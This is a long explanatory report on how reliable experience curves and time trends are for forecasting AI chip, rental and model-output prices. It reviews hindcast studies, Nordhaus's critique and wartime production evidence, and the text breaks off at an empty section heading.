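# How reliable experience curves are for forecasting the cost of AI computing and AI output

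## What an experience curve is and which AI prices it is used to forecast

An experience curve describes how the cost of making a product falls as more of it is made. Each time cumulative production, the total output so far, doubles, the cost of one more unit falls by roughly the same percentage. Researchers have fitted such curves to aircraft, chemicals, solar panels and memory chips, and companies and governments use them to project what a product will cost as production continues. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now use experience curves, or simpler trends over time, to project the prices of the chips that run AI models, of renting those chips and of the models' output. Some then use these projections to forecast when advanced AI will arrive.

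### From airplanes to whole industries

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the founding paper on experience curves in 1936, after cost studies that Colasuonno (1967) traces back to 1922 in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. Wright plotted cost, and labour in particular, against an airplane's place in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line, which means that every doubling of the sequence number cut labour by about the same proportion. Wright credited workers' growing skill, fewer changes to disrupt their work, set-up time spread over more airplanes, and better tooling, which let less skilled people do the work. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences* that Wright had little data, with fewer than 150 airplanes in one series and fewer than 40 in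 the other. Wright also assumed that the factory would make no major changes to the airplane.

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, turned the finding into a claim about whole industries. In *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, BCG's founder, Bruce Henderson, recalls that the firm coined the name in 1966, after comparing a trade association's data on semiconductor prices with the industry's cumulative volume. For one group of products, prices after inflation had fallen by about 25% each time cumulative volume doubled. By 1968, BCG claimed that the total cost of getting a product to its user, including research and advertising, fell by 20 to 30% per doubling, "without limit". The firm added that costs fall only if managers force them down.

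*From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of space launch costs, distinguishes Wright's learning curve from BCG's experience curve. A learning curve tracks one technology as its makers standardise it and scale it up, while an experience curve tracks a whole product category through new processes, market changes and jumps between generations. Only the experience curve can apply to AI chips, because designers release a new generation every year or two.

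### The formula and the time trend

In symbols, the unit cost after n units is

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever n was to begin with, so the fall per doubling, or learning rate, is

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b).

If the first unit costs $1,000 and b is 0.322, the learning rate is 20%, so the second unit costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. These three doublings cut the cost by 49% and take only seven more units. The next three cut it to $262, but not until the 64th unit. Each doubling lowers the cost by the same 20% but takes twice as many additional units as the one before, so the cost falls more slowly with each unit.

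Many authors quote the share of cost that remains after a doubling, not the share that disappears, so an "80% curve" has a learning rate of 20%. Wright's formula described the average labour over all airplanes built so far, whereas J. R. Crawford, who worked from Second World War data, applied it to each successive unit, as the formula above does. The result also depends on what counts as a unit. *From Sputnik to Starship* counts kilograms of payload, not rockets, and finds that launch cost per kilogram is about 0.34% lower for each 1% increase in cumulative payload, which gives a b of 0.34 and a learning rate of about 21%. The choice of unit matters a good deal for AI chips, because the number of chips grows far more slowly than the computing power they supply.

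The rival model is the time trend, in which cost falls by a constant percentage g each year whatever anyone produces:

C(t) = C(0) × (1 − g)^t.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) treats a time trend, in which the price falls at a steady rate each year, as a generalisation of Moore's law, the observation that chip makers fit more transistors onto a chip at a steady pace. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that a time trend is hard to tell from an experience curve because the two formulas give identical forecasts if cumulative production grows at a steady rate. In the paper's 41-year solar panel series, cumulative production grew by about 37% a year and the price fell by about 11% a year. Those figures fit either a time trend of 11% or an experience curve with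 a b of 0.38 and a learning rate of 23%.

Experience curves and time trends give different forecasts when production growth speeds up or slows down. With a learning rate of 20% and cumulative production that doubles every two years, cost falls by 10.6% a year. If growth then slows so that a doubling takes four years, the experience curve forecasts a fall of 5.4% a year, while the time trend still forecasts 10.6%. On past data the two models have forecast about equally well, and Lafond and colleagues consider the time trend more convenient when business goes on as usual. The experience curve is worth the extra trouble when someone wants to know how a change in production would affect cost, and then only if production actually drives cost down.

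### Cost and price

Cost is what the maker spends on a unit. Price is what the buyer pays. The gross margin links them: it is the share of the price that the seller keeps after the direct cost of making the product, so that

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin).

If a chip costs $6,000 to make and sells for $24,000, its gross margin is 75%. Suppose the maker doubles its cumulative production and the cost falls by 20%, to $4,800. If the maker keeps the same margin, the price also falls by 20%, to $19,200. If it keeps the same price, its margin rises to 80%. If instead the cost stays at $6,000 but a rival forces the price down to $12,000, a curve fitted to prices will show a halving even though the chip is no cheaper to make.

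The difference between price and cost matters because many published experience curves use prices. Companies rarely disclose what a unit costs them, so Lafond and colleagues had to rely largely on prices, and they warn that the result misleads whenever prices and costs change at different rates. The University of Tokyo's *Lecture Notes Vol. 5_1 for Management Strategy* (2006) describe average shipment price as the usual substitute for cost in industry-wide curves. BCG's founding evidence was semiconductor prices, although its conclusion was about costs. By 1974, BCG's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed* was describing products whose prices barely moved for years while the leader's margin widened.

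Physical measures of cost have the opposite weakness, since they can fall much faster than prices. In Mishina's study of Boeing's B-17 bomber, the direct labour needed for an airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, roughly a tenth as many. The price that the US government paid fell by only 40%, from $242,200 to $144,824, so a price forecast based on the labour curve would have been badly wrong. Materials made up most of the airplane's total cost, and Boeing had improved the airplane a great deal in the meantime, so Boeing's margin need not explain the gap.

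### The chain behind an AI answer

At least six kinds of company are involved when a chatbot answers a question. The Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Chip factories, above all those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, use these machines to make processors, then join the processors to memory in a step called advanced packaging. Specialised manufacturers supply the memory, which is stacked beside the processor so that data can move quickly. Chip designers such as Nvidia design and sell the finished AI chips, or accelerators. Cloud providers buy accelerators by the thousand and rent them out by the hour. AI labs use the accelerators to train models and run them for customers, whom they charge by the token, a unit of text usually somewhat shorter than a word.

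Each company's price in the AI supply chain is part of the next company's cost. A fall in the chip factory's costs therefore lowers the price for the AI user only if every company in the chain passes it on.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examines how many sellers each step has and rates all the steps on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index is the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

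| Step | Serious suppliers, July 2026 | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines (EUV) | 1: ASML | about 10,000 |
| Chip factory (advanced packaging) | 1: TSMC, with about 90% | 8,100 |
| Memory for AI chips | 3: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 4,174 |
| Chip designer | 1 firm with about 86% | no figure |
| Cloud provider | 3 firms with 63% between them | 1,410 |
| AI lab | about 12; the largest has 19% | about 1,150 |

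Some rows rest on stronger evidence than others. For the factory step, Akimitsu also gives a 92% share of the most advanced chip production, but that is the share for all of Taiwan, not one company, and it comes from a 2021 source. The figures for AI labs come from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, so they leave out everyone who goes straight to a lab's own app. Nvidia's dominance in chip design may also be weakening. According to the research group Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power was double the previous quarter's and matched that of 2 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that the industry usually uses as a unit of computing power.

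A step with few sellers also matters more to the final price if it makes up a large part of the cost. Akimitsu uses the standard result that a small rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. The Korean outlet Digital Today reports that memory accounted for 63% of what four companies spent on components for AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, against 15% for packaging and about 13% for the processor itself. At those shares, a 10% rise in memory prices adds about 6% to the cost of components, while a 10% rise in packaging prices adds 1.5%.

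### Three AI prices

"The price of AI" can mean at least three things. One is price-performance, the computing speed per dollar of chip price. Epoch AI estimates it by dividing the total computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Price-performance has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), and Epoch AI (2026) still gave 49% as the current rate in November. The price of a given amount of computing speed therefore fell by about a third each year. Most of this came from new generations of chips, since the price of the H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The measure also mixes price with cost. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's margin, but counts Google's and Amazon's at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners.

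The rental price, what a customer pays to use one chip for an hour, has behaved differently. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for AI coding agents and for image and video generation outran the supply of chips of every age, and a jump in memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators put off buying them. Most of the market had expected H100 rents to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which compute more cheaply, came into service. SemiAnalysis has a stake in this market because it sells data on it and helps to arrange rentals, but later figures from elsewhere are higher still. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate at $3.53, well above the $2.74 paid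 in actual deals.

Price at fixed capability is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that it falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year for frontier models, on tests that include knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A score that cost $10 to reach one year would cost $1 to $2 the next. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied across tasks. Customers' bills may not fall as fast. Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, and a customer who always wants the best model may pay as much as before, or more.

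These prices can move in opposite directions because they depend on different things. A rough identity connects two of them:

price of an answer = chip-hours needed × rental price ÷ (1 − the lab's gross margin).

If rents rise by 38%, as they did in the SemiAnalysis figures, but better software and smaller models cut the chip-hours needed for an answer to a fifth, the answer still becomes about 72% cheaper at an unchanged margin. The fall in the computing needed to reach a given performance is called algorithmic progress, and it does not depend directly on how many chips factories have made. Price-performance can also improve while rents rise, because buyers of new chips get more speed for their money even when there are too few chips to meet demand.

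Which of these three prices, if any, can a forecaster project from an experience curve? This matters because many forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, and of how fast it will grow afterwards, assume that computing keeps getting cheaper. If computing speed per dollar grows 49% a year, a fixed chip budget buys 7.3 times as much speed after five years. The ends of Epoch AI's interval give 4.7 and 12.6 times as much, and a rate of 20% gives only 2.5 times. But a dollar spent renting H100s on one-year contracts bought 28% fewer hours in March 2026 than in October 2025.

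## The case for trusting experience curves: their record on past technologies

The main reason to trust experience curves is that they have forecast well for products whose later prices are known. Three linked studies tested them with hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only the data up to a past date and then compared with what happened. A hindcast is a stricter test than fitting a curve to a finished series, because a flexible enough curve can closely fit any data already available. However, the three studies support one another less than studies by three separate groups would, because the complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer is an author of all of them and they all rest mainly on the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database.

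### Six rules on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues gathered yearly costs and production for 62 products, mostly chemicals, electronics and energy technologies, plus a few others such as beer. Each series covered 10 to 39 consecutive years. The researchers fitted six forecasting rules to the early part of each series, forecast the later years, and repeated this from every possible starting date. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of its ratio to the actual cost, so a forecast three times too high counted as much as one three times too low.

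| What drives cost down, according to the rule | How the forecasts did |
|---|---|
| Cumulative production (the experience curve) | Best overall |
| Cumulative production a year earlier | About as good |
| Time alone (the time trend) | Close behind, slightly worse over long horizons |
| Each year's production | Worse over short horizons |
| Cumulative and yearly production together | Worse over long horizons |
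| Cumulative production and time together | Large, erratic errors |

Rules that predicted cost from two variables made worse forecasts because they could fit past data more flexibly. The rule that combined cumulative production with time fit the known data well, but its forecasts for later years were so inaccurate that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. With only 10 or 20 yearly figures, it is hard to separate the effect of production from the effect of time.

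The gaps between the other five rules were small. Errors varied about ten times more between products than between rules, so accuracy depended more on the product than on the rule. The square root of the logarithmic error rose steadily, by about 2.5 percentage points for each extra year ahead. Because the square root grows in a straight line, the error itself grows at an increasing rate, so the figure does not mean that price forecasts drift off by 2.5% a year.

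The study also gives some support for applying the method to computing. Transistors and beer followed the same kinds of curve, though transistors improved much faster, so information technology did not need a separate rule. Over very long spans, however, computers have improved at an accelerating rate, and Nagy and colleagues suspect that a time trend would perform much worse than the experience curve over such periods.

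### How far off a forecast should be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large an error to expect when forecasting a technology's cost from its trend over time alone. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by the technology's average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the price by 10% this year, every later forecast starts from the higher price. Nagy and colleagues had instead forecast from a line fitted to the whole record. Starting from the latest price proved more accurate, especially over short horizons.

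For 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond estimated the average yearly change in cost from just five yearly changes, then forecast up to 20 years ahead where the series was long enough, making 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's usual year-to-year noise so that errors could be compared across technologies as different as milk and transistors. Once the model allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the next year, the errors followed one predictable distribution at every horizon. Without that adjustment, the model's expected squared errors were only about half the actual ones.

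Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, although few series are long enough to test this well. Errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, which is what we would expect if each technology keeps improving at a fairly constant rate.

### The error formula for an experience curve

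Lafond and colleagues extended this approach from time trends to experience curves. They kept 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown.

1. Estimate how much the industry had made before the record starts. If first-year production was Q and production grew at a rate g, the earlier total is Q ÷ g.
2. Take the logarithms of cost and of cumulative production, and work out how much each changed every year.
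3. Fit a straight line through the origin to these pairs of changes. Its slope is −b, where b is the exponent of the experience curve. In a year without any growth in cumulative production, the line implies no change in cost.
4. Measure how widely the real changes scatter around the line. The standard deviation of this scatter, σ, is the technology's noise.
5. Start from the latest cost and lower it along the slope by as much as cumulative production will grow over the forecast period.

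The traditional method fits a line to the levels of cost and production, which assumes that cost returns to the line after every shock. A model of yearly changes doesn't make that assumption, and Lafond and colleagues found that it usually fitted these data better.

The expected squared error of the forecast, in logarithms, is

E² = σ² × (τ + F² ÷ S)

where τ is the number of years ahead, F is the total growth in the logarithm of cumulative production over those years, and S is the sum of the squared yearly growth figures in the record. The noise σ² scales everything. The τ stands for future shocks, one for each year, and no amount of past data removes it. F² ÷ S is there because the forecaster has only an estimate of b. It grows when the forecast covers much more production growth than the record contains, and it shrinks as the record gets longer.

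If cumulative production grows by the same proportion every year, the formula becomes

E² = σ² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

where m is the number of yearly changes in the record. For a forecast ten years ahead based on five yearly changes, the bracket comes to 10 + 20 = 30. Forty yearly changes reduce it to 12.5, and the typical error, the square root of E², falls by about a third. A change in growth has the opposite effect. With five yearly changes and a five-year forecast, the bracket is 10 if production keeps growing at its past rate, but 25 if the growth rate doubles. An experience curve is therefore least certain when production grows much faster than before.

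Shocks that carry over also multiply E² by about (1 + ρ)² ÷ (1 + ρ²) when the forecast horizon and the data record are both long, where ρ measures the carry-over. The average ρ across the technologies was 0.19, which makes the factor 1.37.

E is in logarithms, so it converts to a multiple of the forecast cost. The table applies the formula to three of the study's noise figures, assuming a record of ten yearly changes and steady growth. About two times in three, the real cost should be within the listed multiple of the forecast, above or below.

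| Technology | Noise (σ) | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 51 | 0.068 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Solar modules | 0.145 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| DRAM, the main memory chip in computers | 0.380 | 3.4 times | 7.3 times |

Farmer and Lafond found that noise rises almost in step with a technology's rate of improvement. A forecast for a fast-improving technology can still be useful despite a large error. Over the whole record, the cost of DRAM fell about ninefold in a typical five years. Even at the unfavourable end of the range, with a cost 3.4 times higher than forecast, a buyer would pay well under half the starting price.

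In the hindcasts, the forecast errors were about as large as the formula implies. The experience curve and the time trend usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. The experience curve was only slightly more accurate, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. Lafond and colleagues also gave it an advantage by using the true figures for future production, which anyone forecasting today has to guess.

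### Why the two models tie

Steady growth in production explains why experience curves and time trends forecast costs about equally well. If the logarithm of cumulative production grows by a constant r a year, the logarithm of cost on an experience curve falls by a constant b × r a year, as it would on a time trend. Under steady growth, the formula for the expected forecast error is also the same for both models.

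Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues checked it on their 62 products. They measured b directly and also computed it by dividing the yearly fall in cost by the yearly growth of cumulative production, and the two figures agreed closely. In almost every case, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially.

This steadiness arises partly because a running total smooths out jumps in yearly output. By Lafond and colleagues' approximation, if output grows by 10% a year on average and its growth rate typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth rate of the running total varies by only about 2 points. Cumulative production then tracks time so closely that it is hard to tell from the data which of the two cost depends on.

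The two forecasts differ only when r changes, because the time trend doesn't depend on r. Nagy and colleagues' database had too few products with such a change to show which forecast would be right. The record therefore supports both models when production grows steadily, but provides little evidence about a sudden boom or slump.

### One forecast checked: solar modules

Farmer and Lafond illustrated their method with solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the 33 yearly changes before that, the logarithm of the price had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, with noise of 0.15. They set the carry-over at 0.63, the value that best matched the errors in all their hindcasts.

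The central forecast for 2023, ten years ahead, is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) = $0.30 per watt.

For the error band, the bracket is 10 + 100 ÷ 33 = 13.0, and a carry-over of 0.63 gives a factor of 1.90. So

E² = 0.15² × 1.90 × 13.0 = 0.56

and E is 0.75. A 95% band is about two of these either way. In logarithms that is 1.49, or a factor of about 4.5, so the band runs from $0.07 to $1.34 per watt. (Farmer and Lafond's fuller formula puts the top at $1.29.)

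*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the cost of a solar module in 2023 at $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The paper also converts module costs to a slightly different measure of capacity, so the comparable figure may be a little lower. The forecast was about 30% too high, but the actual price was well inside the forecast band. Module prices fell by about 12% a year, compared with a forecast of just under 10%.

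The central forecast did well for ten years. The band is much weaker evidence, because it ranged from a 92% fall to a 64% rise and few outcomes would have been outside it. In addition, Farmer and Lafond chose solar as a showcase after its price had fallen for decades. An experience curve would have given almost the same result, because the two models fit the solar record about equally well.

Many planners would otherwise use expert judgement or detailed engineering models, which have often done worse than experience curves. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer examined integrated assessment models, the large models of the economy and climate that the UN's climate panel uses, which in the past overestimated the cost of renewable energy by a wide margin. In the panel's latest set,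 85% of the scenarios still put the cost of solar in 2040 above the median from Baumgärtner and Farmer's experience curves. Most of this gap came from outdated starting prices and disappeared when they reset every scenario to the true cost in 2020.

### Four models for solar costs outside the panel

Baumgärtner and Farmer assembled about 20,000 data points on solar and wind power, covering more than 60 countries for each. Panels trade on a world market, so their price is much the same almost everywhere. Other costs of a solar plant, such as the remaining equipment, installation and permits, vary a good deal from country to country. For these costs the study compared three experience curves with a time trend:

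- a curve in which cost falls as the whole world installs more solar power;
- a curve in which each country's cost falls as that country installs more, with one learning rate for all countries;
- a curve of the same national kind, but with a separate learning rate for each country;
- a time trend with the same yearly fall in every country.

The researchers fitted each model to five years of data at a time and forecast the years that followed. The curve with a separate learning rate for each country forecast least accurately, because five years of one country's data are too few to estimate that rate reliably. The other three models, including the time trend, showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The test is weak, because costs in the 42 countries with usable data moved so closely together that they amounted to only about five independent series.

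Baumgärtner and Farmer chose the worldwide curve because it gave tighter error bands than the national curve with a shared rate, and those bands fitted the data better at every forecast horizon except one year. National curves also imply that costs in different countries drift apart, but the gaps have narrowed.

For their main forecast, however, they used a time trend, because it is simpler and needs no guess about future production. It puts the average cost of solar electricity in 2050 at about $8 per megawatt-hour, while an experience curve gives $12 to $15 under plausible plans for cutting emissions. The forecasts differ because production cannot keep growing at its present rate. If it did, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, leaving little to build after that. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider the difference small compared with the uncertainty in either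 forecast. Still, it is the clearest case in these studies where the choice of model changes the answer, and past data cannot show which model is right.

An experience curve can also go wrong when only some of a product's costs are falling, as with wind power. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the cost of wind power should approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. A single curve fitted to the total cost would eventually fall below that floor.

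### Do the data favour successes?

Lafond and colleagues warn that their data probably have "a strong sample bias", because the series come from published experience curves and not from a representative sample of products. Researchers seldom publish a curve for a product that failed to get cheaper. Farmer and Lafond also filtered their data, dropping the 13 of 66 technologies without a statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, petrol, maize, gas pipelines and nuclear power, which had become much more expensive. They judged improvement on each full record, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict. A forecaster in 1970 could not have excluded nuclear power on the basis of its later cost increases.

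The filter distorts the error estimates less than one might expect. A product whose price hardly moves is easy to forecast, and refined sugar, one of the 13, was among the best-forecast products in the earlier study by Nagy and colleagues, which did not require products to have improved. Farmer and Lafond also removed a random half of their technologies 10,000 times, and the way errors grew with forecast distance did not change. However, that check does not account for products that never entered the database. The filter matters more to someone who wants to apply a curve to a new product, because the studies cannot be used to estimate how likely that product is to keep getting cheaper.

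The sample also includes few industries that stopped growing. Lafond and colleagues kept only technologies whose production had increased, and Nagy and colleagues found few products whose yearly output had dropped much. Hardly any of these series can therefore show how well experience curves work when production slows.

### Prices, and how many sellers set them

Lafond and colleagues relied largely on prices, but Farmer and Lafond describe almost the same data as mostly costs, with a few prices. It is therefore unclear from these papers how many of the 51 series track production costs. Tests on prices are useful to a buyer who wants to forecast a price. They are a poorer guide to production costs, partly because, as Lafond and colleagues point out, a company may set prices with its own learning in mind. For instance, it may sell below cost early on to win volume, and its price then falls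 more slowly than its cost.

None of the three studies records how many companies sold each product, so readers can't use them to count how many of the 51 products came from industries with few sellers, or to compare the errors in those industries with the rest. Chemicals and basic metals account for 40 of the 51, and many of the chemical figures come from a book BCG published in 1972, so much of the record covers one sector before the mid-1970s.

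The noise figures also cannot show whether concentrated markets added to the noise. The four electronics series (transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes) have the highest noise, between 0.23 and 0.38, and no other technology exceeds 0.16. But these four also improved fastest, and noise rises with the speed of improvement.

Solar module prices are one hint that competition matters. Baumgärtner and Farmer left Japan out of their forecast of module costs because protection had separated Japanese prices from the world price after 2010. Chinese modules now cost about a sixth as much as modules in protected markets such as Japan. The world experience curve would have badly underestimated what Japanese buyers paid for the same technology.

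## The case that time and research, not production, drive costs down

An experience curve can forecast well even if production isn't what lowers costs. The hindcasts tested whether cost and cumulative production keep moving together, and the results would have been much the same if costs had fallen for some other reason while production grew. Critics of experience curves think this often happens. In their view, research, better materials and ideas from other industries lower costs year after year, and production grows partly because the product is getting cheaper. If they are right, building more of something does little to make it cheaper.

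### How a false learning rate arises

The economist William Nordhaus put the argument into algebra because modellers of energy and climate policy had begun to choose technologies by their learning rates. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, which the *Energy Journal* published in 2014, starts from two equations. One describes how fast cost, and with it price, falls each year:

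p = h + b × g

Here g is the growth rate of output, b is the true exponent of the experience curve, and h is outside progress, meaning every fall in cost that does not come from experience with the product. (If output has always grown at a steady rate, cumulative production grows at that same rate, so g can stand for both.) The other equation describes demand:

g = z + ε × p

where z is the growth that would happen even at a constant price, for instance because incomes rise, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise for each 1% fall in price.

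Someone who fits an experience curve to this product's history measures p ÷ g, the fall in cost for each 1% of growth in cumulative production. Solving the two equations gives

p ÷ g = (h + b × z) ÷ (z + ε × h).

The measured slope equals b when h is zero. Otherwise it reflects outside progress and demand as well as learning, and it is too steep as long as b × ε is less than 1.

A product can show a learning rate of about 13% even if production does nothing to lower its cost (b = 0). If outside progress lowers its cost and price by 1% a year, and demand grows by 4% a year on its own plus 1% for each 1% fall in price, then output grows by 5% a year. The measured exponent is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, which gives a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−0.2), or about 13%. Cumulative production takes about 14 years to double at this pace, and outside progress alone lowers the cost by about 13% in that time.

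A second product has the same demand, a true exponent of 0.2 and no outside progress. Its output also grows by 5% a year and its cost also falls by 1% a year. The two histories are identical, so a researcher could not tell the products apart even with perfect data on price and output. Nordhaus also works out a mixed case, in which a true exponent of 0.25 (a learning rate of 16%) and the same 1% of outside progress produce a measured exponent of 0.4 (24%).

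A falling cost and growing output are enough to produce a false learning rate, even if customers don't respond to price. In this example, customers who buy more as prices fall make the false rate slightly smaller. If they ignored price, output would grow by only 4% and the measured exponent would be 0.25. The response to price matters most for a product with little growth of its own. If z is zero and sales rise by 3% for each 1% fall in price, the exponent is one third, a learning rate of 21%, and the supposed experience curve is just the demand curve with its axes swapped.

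Nordhaus then tested how stable estimates from real data are. For the US business sector outside farming between 1948 and 2007, a learning equation without a time trend gave a plausible exponent of 0.28. Adding a time trend raised the exponent to 2.15, which would mean that costs fall by more than three quarters per doubling. Among 34 major industries, only four had an exponent between 0 and 0.5 without the time trend, and the estimates with and without it were almost uncorrelated. However, these industries are very broad, including retail trade and rail transport, and few people would expect a product-level regularity to show up cleanly in them. The tests show that such data cannot separate learning from time, but they do not show that learning is absent.

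The mistake is expensive when a planner uses the curve to decide what to build. A model with learning assumes that each unit made today lowers the cost of every later unit. If the exponent of 0.2 is false and the planner discounts future savings at 5% a year, Nordhaus calculates that the model understates the true cost of one more unit by 39 to 51%.

### Research behind the curve

Nordhaus combines everything other than learning into one number. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, looked for these other factors in one large American company's records on 221 specialty chemicals and in interviews with its staff. They fitted experience curves and then asked why cost followed production more closely for some chemicals than for others. The fit was closest for chemicals on which the company had run specific cost-cutting projects, above all research into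 the manufacturing process.

That research generally did not come from lessons learned in production. The company chose projects by how much of a product it expected to sell, since a saving on each kilogram is worth more when more kilograms will be sold. It expected products that had sold well to keep selling well, so it did more research on them, and this is why cumulative output was linked to cost.

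This is one company, but it is relevant because chemicals supply much of the evidence for experience curves. The finding also undermines the simple time trend. If companies do more research when they expect more sales, a buyer who credibly promises large orders can still bring costs down, perhaps before the factory has made anything. Likewise, a surge in output that everyone expects to be brief would lower costs much less than the curve implies.

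Other critics point to products that improved before anyone sold them. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee published a study of 13 science-based technologies in 2015. *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, Funk's later article in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes most of the rapid gains in cost and performance to new materials that made better use of some physical effect. Production cannot explain progress made before it began. But an experience curve starts with the first unit, so these cases show that costs can fall without production and leave open whether production speeds up improvement later.

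Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, compared 28 fields of technology and found that performance improved at a close to constant yearly rate in all of them. When they plotted performance against the number of patents instead, the fit was very poor in nine fields. In a 2014 working paper of the same title, Magee and colleagues had concluded that a time trend better describes long-run progress across many designs, while an experience curve may suit a single design in a single factory. The distinction matters for AI chips because their price-performance improves mainly through new designs. However, the study had production figures only for integrated circuits and measured effort by patents in the other fields. Patents are closer to research than to production, so the nine poor fits also weaken the case that research drives costs.

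### The wartime test

Separating the effect of experience on cost from the effect of time requires products whose output rose sharply and then fell for reasons unrelated to their cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses hundreds of such products from American military production during the Second World War. Lafond and Farmer also worked on the hindcast studies, so the paper is not an independent check on them, but it tests an assumption that those studies did not.

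Military need decided how much the factories made. The government's criteria for placing contracts included price in 1940, but not by March 1942. Speed of delivery was then the first criterion, and the only other two were rules for making good use of existing factories and machinery. Output of many weapons rose steeply, levelled off and fell. Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut back sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling throughout, roughly along a straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales.

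Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets. For each, they estimated how much cost fell every month regardless of production, which they attributed to time, and how much it fell in proportion to the growth of cumulative production, which they attributed to experience. They could separate the two effects because cumulative production and time were less closely correlated than in an earlier study of the chemical industry, at 0.59 to 0.86 compared with more than 0.9.

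| Data | Learning rate if time is ignored | Learning rate with time included | Share of cost fall credited to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 67% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 46% |

Ignoring time inflated the learning rate in all three sets, as Nordhaus's algebra predicts, and nearly doubled it in two of them. But experience still accounted for a substantial share of the cost decline in each. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), attributes the decline to experience and time in "roughly similar proportions."

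The three results are not equally solid. The labour figures held up under nearly every change of method, but they come mostly from aircraft and leave out materials and machinery. Labour hours fell more than seven times as fast as unit costs, perhaps partly because of extra machinery. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite an earlier study of the Liberty cargo ships in which added capital accounted for most of the gain in labour productivity. The contract prices are the weakest evidence. When the calculation includes time, the effect of experience on these prices is not statistically significant, and it disappears if each branch can have its own time trend.

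The study also had to guess how much of each product factories had made before the war. Other plausible guesses often attribute more of the fall in cost to time, though never more than about 70%. There were no monthly figures on research for each product, so "experience" in the table includes any research that grew along with output. The table therefore shows that higher production accounts, by one route or another, for roughly half of the fall in cost, but not that workers learned by doing.

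Individual products differed widely from the average. Mishina found that efficiency at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped improving when the company cut production, which is evidence against cumulative production as the cause. Ford's armoured car, however, kept improving. Most wartime factories also made thousands of copies of a fixed design. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer warn that this makes the wartime evidence less informative about products that go through successive designs, as AI chips do.

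### When costs rise with experience

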